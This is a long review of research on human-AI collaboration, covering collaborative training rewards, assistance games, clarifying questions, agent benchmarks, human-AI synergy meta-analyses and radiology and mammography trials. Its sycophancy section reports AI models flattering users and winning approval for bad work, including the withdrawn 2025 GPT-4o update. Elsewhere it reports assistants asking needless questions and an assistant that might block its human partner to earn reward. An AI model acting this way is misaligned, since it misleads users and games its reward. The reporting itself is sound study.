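On the document task, the researchers also trained models with the same three terms but scored only the immediate reply. These models did worse than the ones whose reward also counted later turns, so the improvement came partly from the longer horizon.

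Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than the original model's users. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users. One person praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", while a user of the original model complained that it had agreed with nearly everything.

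This is fairly good evidence that a longer-sighted reward can produce an assistant that people prefer. It is weaker evidence that they wrote better documents, because they graded their own work. Participants also had to complete at least eight rounds of conversation, so the study can't show how someone who wanted a quick draft would have felt about the questions. And a model that gets 16.5% of maths problems right benefits far more from a user's help than a current model would.

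The simulated user is a more lasting problem. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, doesn't get bored and always has a goal to refer to. If real people behave differently, the assistant will have been trained for the wrong kind of user.

### Practising with the wrong partner

Researchers had studied this problem in games before language models became assistants. Programs that practise against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why the same training can fail when the human is a partner. In the paper's competitive example, a program that should earn 3 points gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, a program that should earn 8 points gets 1 if its partner makes an unexpected move.

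Researchers tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, and others with a population of similar agents. A third group practised with a crude imitation of a human player, which the researchers built from about eight recorded games in each kitchen.

Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation human scored significantly higher overall. They scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining two.

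In one kitchen, the other agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they would walk round the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the imitation human couldn't do. The final score counts only soups, so it doesn't show who had to adapt. The imitation human resembled real people poorly in the two kitchens where the agent trained with it had no clear advantage. A rough model of people can therefore be better than none, but its quality limits what training can achieve.

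Later work varied the practice partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many partners, none of which preferred particular ingredients. When its partner picked up only tomatoes, the agent added onions anyway, and the mixed soups they made were worth nothing. In a test with 25 people in one kitchen, reported in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had learned several ways of playing was the only one of four to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

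Language models still have this problem. In *CollabBench* (2026), language-model agents scored 23.1% lower in a cooking game when their simulated teammates had different personalities than when the teammates were uniform. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of 32 models did worse at mazes when they had to solve them with a copy of themselves.

### Helping with a goal the system doesn't know

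The agent that spoiled the tomato soup had no reason to find out what its partner wanted, because in training every partner had wanted the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this uncertainty part of the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. At each step they both receive

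$$R(s,\, h,\, m;\, \theta)$$

where s is the current situation, h is what the person does, m is what the machine does and θ is the hidden goal. The machine should choose the actions that give the highest expected total over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less. Since the machine's reward depends on θ, it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and hold back when it isn't sure.

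For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of this game, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in a simplified Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1, whoever places it.

With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which raised the share of the house it built from 2.2% to 3.5%. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. An objective that credits an office assistant only for the work it does alone creates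 the same incentive.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper placed about 3% and saved the builder four actions.

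Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF. Their imitator stands in for only the first stage of ordinary assistant training, so their result doesn't show that assistants trained with assistance games would outperform current chatbots. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms with guaranteed near-optimal performance, but the guarantee depends on a demanding assumption, that the person follows one algorithm while the assistant follows another.

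### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that is unsure of the goal has to decide whether to interrupt the user to ask. Suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the user's time, and work based on a misread goal takes 40 minutes to redo. If there is a 30% chance of misreading the goal, the expected loss from going ahead is 12 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 2 minutes, so it should proceed. The break-even point is 3 divided by 40, or 7.5%.

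Here, asking only about unclear requests takes less time than always or never asking. If nine requests in ten carry the 5% risk and one carries the 30% risk, always asking adds 30 minutes over the ten requests. Never asking also adds 30 minutes on average, 18 from the nine clear requests and 12 from the unclear one. Asking only about the unclear request adds 21. To save those 9 minutes, the assistant must be able to tell which request is unclear.

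The example also assumes that the answer removes the risk entirely. If the answer only halves the risk, asking is still worthwhile at a 30% risk, because it takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 6. At a 10% risk, it would save an average of only 2 minutes, so asking would not be worthwhile.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as

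$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

where U(y) is how much the user values a result y. The first part is the best result the assistant can expect to produce once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without one. In the example, V is 12 minutes at a 30% risk. For a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask what wood the table is made of. The answer would remove a lot of uncertainty, but it would be worth little unless the picture was for something like a furniture catalogue.

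*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that calculates whether a question is worth asking. A language model lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then simulates answers to possible questions, estimates how much they would improve the result, and subtracts a penalty for asking. In a test on planning household chores, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions using other researchers' method satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked.

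REVOIR needed no training, so a developer can adjust when an assistant asks for clarification without changing the training reward. But when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models asked for clarification less often.

How much a mistake matters also depends on whether the user can correct it. If the user could fix a misreading in 4 minutes instead of 40, the break-even risk would rise from 7.5% to 75%, and the assistant should usually act first. REVOIR did so when users could easily correct its answers.

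M R and colleagues trained the skill directly. They took very detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was

$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} w_i \chi_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} w_i}$$

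where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail i, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the assistant's description includes it and 0 if not. A question earns nothing unless its answer improves the description. Some of the simulated users also ran out of patience, so a wasted question could cost the assistant the chance to ask a better one.

In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant produced images significantly closer to a reference picture than the same model did before training, with fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than CollabLLM's satisfaction ratings, because the researchers could compare the result with a known target. The target also makes the test artificial, because someone who has a picture to match already knows what they want, whereas people often find out what they want by seeing a draft.

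### How current agents work with people

These experiments mostly used small models or games. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger agents that can run programs and change files through a command line. Each of the benchmark's 101 tasks has two modes. In the first, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the second, a scripted user starts with an incomplete request, then adds details, changes requirements and sometimes proposes something risky, such as bundling sensitive files.

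The same program checks the final result in both modes. In the second mode, checklists are also used to score the collaboration. They cover whether the user could follow and redirect the work, and whether the agent checked its results, recovered from failures, was honest about risks and limits, and left dangerous decisions to the user.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models in each of three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 33 configurations. The joint score in the table is success with the user multiplied by collaboration quality.

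| Model (harness) | Success alone | Success with a user | Collaboration quality | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Terminus-2) | 65.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Codex) | 45.5% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Claude Code) | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Terminus-2) | 52.5% | 54.5% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 58.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 8.5% |

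Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall average, 49.2%, across both success rates and the joint score in all three harnesses. A model's success rate when working alone was a poor predictor of how well it collaborated. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest solo success rate, but its joint score was less than a quarter of Qwen3.8 Max's.

The two rows for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complicate any explanation based on training, because the same model's collaboration quality was nearly four times as high in one harness as in the other. The software around a model may influence its conduct as much as its training does.

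Having a user did not raise success on average. In the Claude Code harness, agents succeeded in 47.4% of runs alone and 46.8% with the user. With the user, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. The agents passed 98.8% of tests of following a series of changed requirements, but they kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% of tests and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%. An agent that does whatever the user last asked can seem cooperative while undoing what the user wanted earlier.

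Some of the benchmark's more alarming figures reflect strict scoring. An agent gets no credit for a type of situation unless it behaves perfectly in at least 75% of cases, so one that manages 74% scores the same as one that always fails. Liu and colleagues also report that 91% of successful runs with a user failed at least one collaboration check, but each task has about 16 checklist items. An agent that passed each of 16 independent checks 86% of the time would fail at least one check in about 91% of runs.

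RealCLI partly addresses a complaint made in two 2026 position papers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers treat a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human at it, and that this steers them towards replacing people. Most benchmarks therefore give no credit for asking a good question, honestly expressing doubt or giving an explanation that teaches the user something.

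Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that a pass-or-fail mark does not measure how well the user and the coding agent understood each other. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the agent misunderstands something new. Agents' code changes also tend to be longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to check. Like the researchers who want agents to show their steps, they would judge an agent partly by how easily people can verify its work.

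Their criticism is slightly out of date, since Liu and colleagues list six earlier coding benchmarks in which a user takes part. The remaining difficulty is cost, so Kulveit and colleagues would use cheap tests without a user for screening, simulated users while developers refine a design, and real people only for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably understate people's tiredness, emotion and bias. RealCLI's scripted user has the same weakness.

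Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, made 115 hours of screen recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI agents on problems from their own jobs. In 692 cases where someone acted on an agent's output, they used it unchanged 66% of the time, modified it 19% of the time and rejected it 15% of the time. Much of this happened where the agent couldn't see it. For example, an architect took a floor plan from the chat and rebuilt its walls in a design program, keeping the zoning but fixing the lobby.

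Recordings like these could provide a partnership reward based on what people did with an agent's work, if a model could interpret them, but current models do this poorly. When forecasting whether people would adopt, modify or reject an output, GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their estimates of people's satisfaction correlated with the real ratings at only 0.38 and 0.08, and models tended to predict high ratings too often. Judging a short chat, as CollabLLM's training requires, is easier than judging an hour of an architect's work, but these results still justify caution about any reward that depends on a language model's judgement of how well a collaboration went.

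### Needless questions and flattery

An assistant can also score well on a partnership reward and still be a worse partner, most simply by asking too many questions. In CollabLLM's study with real writers, the model instructed to ask questions kept asking unnecessary ones, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". People spent about 10% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and about 6% more with the model instructed to ask questions.

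Training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on ambiguous and clear questions that it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked needlessly about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much trouble a question causes compared with a mistake, as in the 3-minute example.

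Flattery is harder to notice, because the user enjoys it. Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan. Praise might score 0.9 for user approval and 0.2 for the business's later results, while honest criticism scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the developer weights approval and results equally, criticism averages 0.60 and praise 0.55. If approval counts twice as much as results, praise averages 0.67 and criticism 0.57.

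In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

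Laidlaw and colleagues had warned that same month that people who rate replies can be fooled into approving unhelpful ones. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the assistant serves the person's real goal, so the assistant gains nothing by winning approval for bad work. They suggest training coding assistants with tests the user can't see. An assistant would then be rewarded for finding a bug the user had missed, even if the user was already happy. This works for code because someone can write the tests, but nobody has an equivalent for advice about a marriage or a career.

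A reward for making the partner comfortable has a similar weakness. Half of the *CollabBench* reward measures progress in the game, and the other half rates how well each step suits the simulated teammate's personality. Training with it raised game scores by 19.5% and ratings for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy by 24.4%. Reassuring an anxious teammate does little harm in a cooking game, but in other settings an anxious person may want reassurance when they need to hear that they have made a mistake.

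Evidence suggests that asking users what they think of an assistant would not reveal that it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who rewarded satisfaction or repeat use would train the model to flatter them more.

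## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone?

Even if an assistant asks sensible questions and avoids flattery, its user may end up with a worse result than the assistant would have produced alone. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Suppose doctors reach the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, an AI system in 85%, and doctors using the system in 80%. The system improves the doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points, but synergy is minus 5 points because doctors using the system are less accurate than the system alone. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge should buy the system, but one that was free to choose and cared only about accuracy should let the system decide by itself.

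### A common scale for different experiments

Some experiments measure accuracy, others the time taken or the quality of an essay. To pool them, researchers convert each difference into Hedges' g:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average scores, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small experiments. The first comparison uses the person alone as the baseline, and the synergy comparison uses either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person with AI scores higher than 69% of people without it.

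A value of g doesn't show the size of the raw gain or its practical value. A tool that adds 5 points to a test score has a g of 0.5 if scores typically vary by 10 points, but a g of 1.0 in a more similar group whose scores vary by 5. A g of 0.5 for speed may also be worth far less to an employer than the same g for accuracy.

Comparing the pair with whichever side had the higher measured average alone also biases the test slightly against the pair. If people and AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that higher score. With 50 independent scores on each side, this bias averages about 0.08, too small to explain an average loss of 0.2 or more.

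### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents did nearly all the work. They searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. By October 26, 2026, they had gone through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, with 1,955 effect sizes, each for one comparison on one measure.

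People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those 54, which supplied 171 effect sizes, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). In the other 88% of experiments, researchers could not tell whether the person was making the AI's work worse.

The same team had done this by hand two years earlier in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). That paper covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, and included only experiments that also tested the AI alone.

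| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over the person alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

The two collections share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. In the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 on creation tasks such as writing. The creation figure rested on 34 effect sizes and was not clearly different from zero, but the team saw it as a reason for hope about generative AI. Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson. The 2026 result is disappointing because that analysis covers only generative AI and the average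 is still negative.

That average is a poor guide to any particular job, because more than 90% of the variation between results in the 2026 analysis reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Eight of the 54 experiments that measured synergy were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20. The estimated gain over the person alone may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished.

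Many of the systems tested in these papers are also much weaker than today's, because the collection includes only peer-reviewed work, which often takes a year or more to appear. The agents that built the collection can make mistakes. A second agent, from a different developer's model family, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The researchers' own checks also covered only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

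Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features associated with better results in the 2026 data. People gained more from AI that was better than they were at the task. That would happen if they usually took its advice, so it isn't evidence of synergy. They also gained more when the AI explained its answers.

Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task showed, on average, a larger gain and better synergy. Chance alone would produce a difference in synergy this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments, which seems right.

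Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, also recommend dividing up roles. They assume that people and AI will collaborate, and ask only how to organise it. Average synergy is −0.35, so it is still worth asking whether people and AI should collaborate on a given task.

### When the person is the stronger partner

In the 2024 data, the best predictor of synergy was whether people or the AI did better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people were better and −0.54 where the AI was better. One research team used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks, and two of the tasks gave opposite results.

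| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 |

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

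A rough calculation supports this. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. If we also assume that the pair was right whenever both were right alone, and wrong whenever both were wrong alone, people must have sided with the right answer on about 60% of these disputed reviews and 86% of the disputed birds to reach the scores in the table. On the disputed reviews, they would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have been right on 69% of them.

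### Whether people had a chance to learn

Participants in these experiments rarely found out whether they had been right to trust the AI. In a study revised in August 2026, Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the correct answers.

People can hardly learn when to overrule an AI system if they never see it fail. Explanations may even make things worse by making wrong answers more convincing. If people are shown the correct answer after each case, they can learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes. Berger and colleagues therefore compared synergy with and without such feedback.

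| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, and the 24 effect sizes with explanations and feedback come from only four papers. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the tasks that came with feedback may have suited collaboration better. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary feedback can establish whether it makes the difference.

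If they are right, the averages from laboratory studies understate how well a person and an AI could perform after practice together. Whether practice helps at work depends on how quickly people find out if a decision was right. A programmer often learns within minutes that a suggestion was wrong, while a radiologist who clears a mammogram may have to wait two years to find out whether that was a mistake.

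### Radiologists who see the AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read some cases with only the X-ray, some with an AI's estimated probability of each condition as well, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. One group read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.

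Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A reader who optimally combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86%, so working together could have improved accuracy.

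Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average it made the radiologists slightly slower and no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make them more accurate. The average effect of the AI's predictions combines a gain in accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent with a loss when it was unsure.

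To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's estimate changes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is the probability the radiologist would give without the AI, p is the probability they give after seeing its prediction, and E is the strength of the AI's evidence. For an ideal radiologist, b and d would both equal 1, and E would include only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the best fit to the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In that fit, they also counted all of the AI's evidence as new, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

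Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that the patient has it. The AI, which has detected the same shadow, predicts 40%. Treated as new evidence, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 6. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to 32%. But the AI's prediction contains no new information, so the radiologist should have stayed at 20%. If the patient is healthy, the advice has made the radiologist's estimate worse.

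Counting the same evidence twice can do harm, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

They then worked out who should read each X-ray for one common finding, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on up to 51% of cases, mostly those where the AI's prediction is uncertain, and usually without seeing that prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would have them work with the AI on far more cases.

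This is strong evidence that showing experts a good prediction isn't enough to produce synergy, but weaker evidence about what trained users could do. The radiologists saw 50 sample cases with the AI's output before starting, which is little practice compared with years of using a tool. Even so, 48% of them improved with its help. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

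### One reader or two

The MASAI trial tested dividing the work between radiologists and AI in a real clinical setting, Swedish breast screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes its design. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, and half the women in the trial got this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten of the mammograms, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first.

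The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group, but found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group.

Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

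| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

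The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it is 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some women who didn't need it, and it will take longer to find out which.

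Even on a cautious reading, the trial is a success, because screening was about as safe and took little more than half the work from radiologists. However, the trial doesn't establish synergy, because it didn't test the AI alone. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the marks.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%. This is only a hint of synergy, because the comparison also depends on how many healthy women each method recalled.

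Earlier studies of the same software allow a rough estimate of what the single reader contributed in MASAI. In those studies, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in the trial, 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers were among the roughly 48,000 mammograms with lower scores, and radiologists would have read between 1,100 and 1,400 of these for each cancer they found. Someone optimising for efficiency might want to let the AI clear these mammograms alone. Whether that is wise depends on how a health service values an early diagnosis against an hour of a radiologist's time.

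Studies other than randomised trials also found higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false alarms fell. These figures again compare radiologists with AI to radiologists without it.

### Whether synergy lasts as AI improves

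Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In the "freestyle" tournaments of the 2000s, players could consult any computer they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes one series in which each side had 60 to 90 minutes, plus a few seconds for every move. *The Rise and Fall* quotes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who concluded from such events that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine but a worse process.

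People still play with the help of computers in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about each move. A post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reports that the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no decisive games. The writer concludes that people no longer add anything.

The draws between these human-computer teams don't prove that the humans add nothing, because no computer competed alone. A fairer test would match a strong team against a program with the same computing power and no human help. But the draws do show that the humans no longer make enough difference for one team to beat another. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so once the machines come close to that, a human partner has little left to improve.

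Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, though most work has no such limit. In the bird experiment, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they scored 9 points higher than people alone. Suppose the AI improves to 95%, while people stay at 81% and still make the right choice in 86% of the cases where they and the AI disagree. Together they would be right 96% of the time, one point better than the AI alone. Once the AI passed about 96%, adding a person would lower the score. To stay useful, people would have to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes as those mistakes became rarer.

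People would also have to keep checking the AI's answers. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on what it costs to keep reviewers attentive. Suppose each check takes a minute of work worth $1, and a manager can't see whether people are really checking, so she pays them a bonus for each error they catch. A $20 bonus makes checking worthwhile if one answer in 20 is wrong, but the bonus has to be $1,000 if only one in 1,000 is wrong. The researchers find that a company may sensibly respond by delaying the better AI, by preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or by dropping the reviewer and accepting the occasional failure.

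The newest medical evidence doesn't yet show that doctors are unnecessary. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In these trials, AI helps a doctor look for something in an image. Comparing doctors who use AI with doctors alone can't show whether AI would do as well without a doctor.

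The two meta-analyses can't establish a trend. Synergy was lower in the 2026 meta-analysis than in the 2024 one, but the intervals overlap and the experiments used different kinds of AI on different tasks. The 2024 results do suggest that synergy will decline, because it was positive where people were better than the AI, and there are fewer such tasks every year.

People may keep an advantage for longer where they know something the AI doesn't. The radiologists did better when they had the patient's history. The AI lacked it because privacy rules and the cost of preparing the records had kept such data out of its training. A hospital could remove that advantage by giving a newer model access to the records.

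## What collaborative tools have done for workers' output and skills

Laboratory experiments usually measure a single session of work. When people use a tool in their jobs for months, researchers can also track workers' output, the quality of their work, and their skills. A tool can improve one of these without the others, and researchers can detect a change in skill only when the person works without the tool.

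Suppose a service worker solves 2 problems an hour before she gets an AI tool and 2.6 with it a year later. On a day when the tool is down, she solves 2.4. If colleagues who never had the tool also went from 2 to 2.4 over the year, she learned nothing extra from it, and it raised her output by 0.2 problems an hour only while she was using it.

None of the main workplace experiments had a condition in which AI worked alone, so they can't measure synergy.

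### Suggestions learned from the best workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-service workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. Their chats averaged about 40 minutes. An AI system built on GPT-3 monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to documentation, and the worker decided what to send. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

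The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so members of the same team got it at different times. This allowed the researchers to estimate its effect with

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

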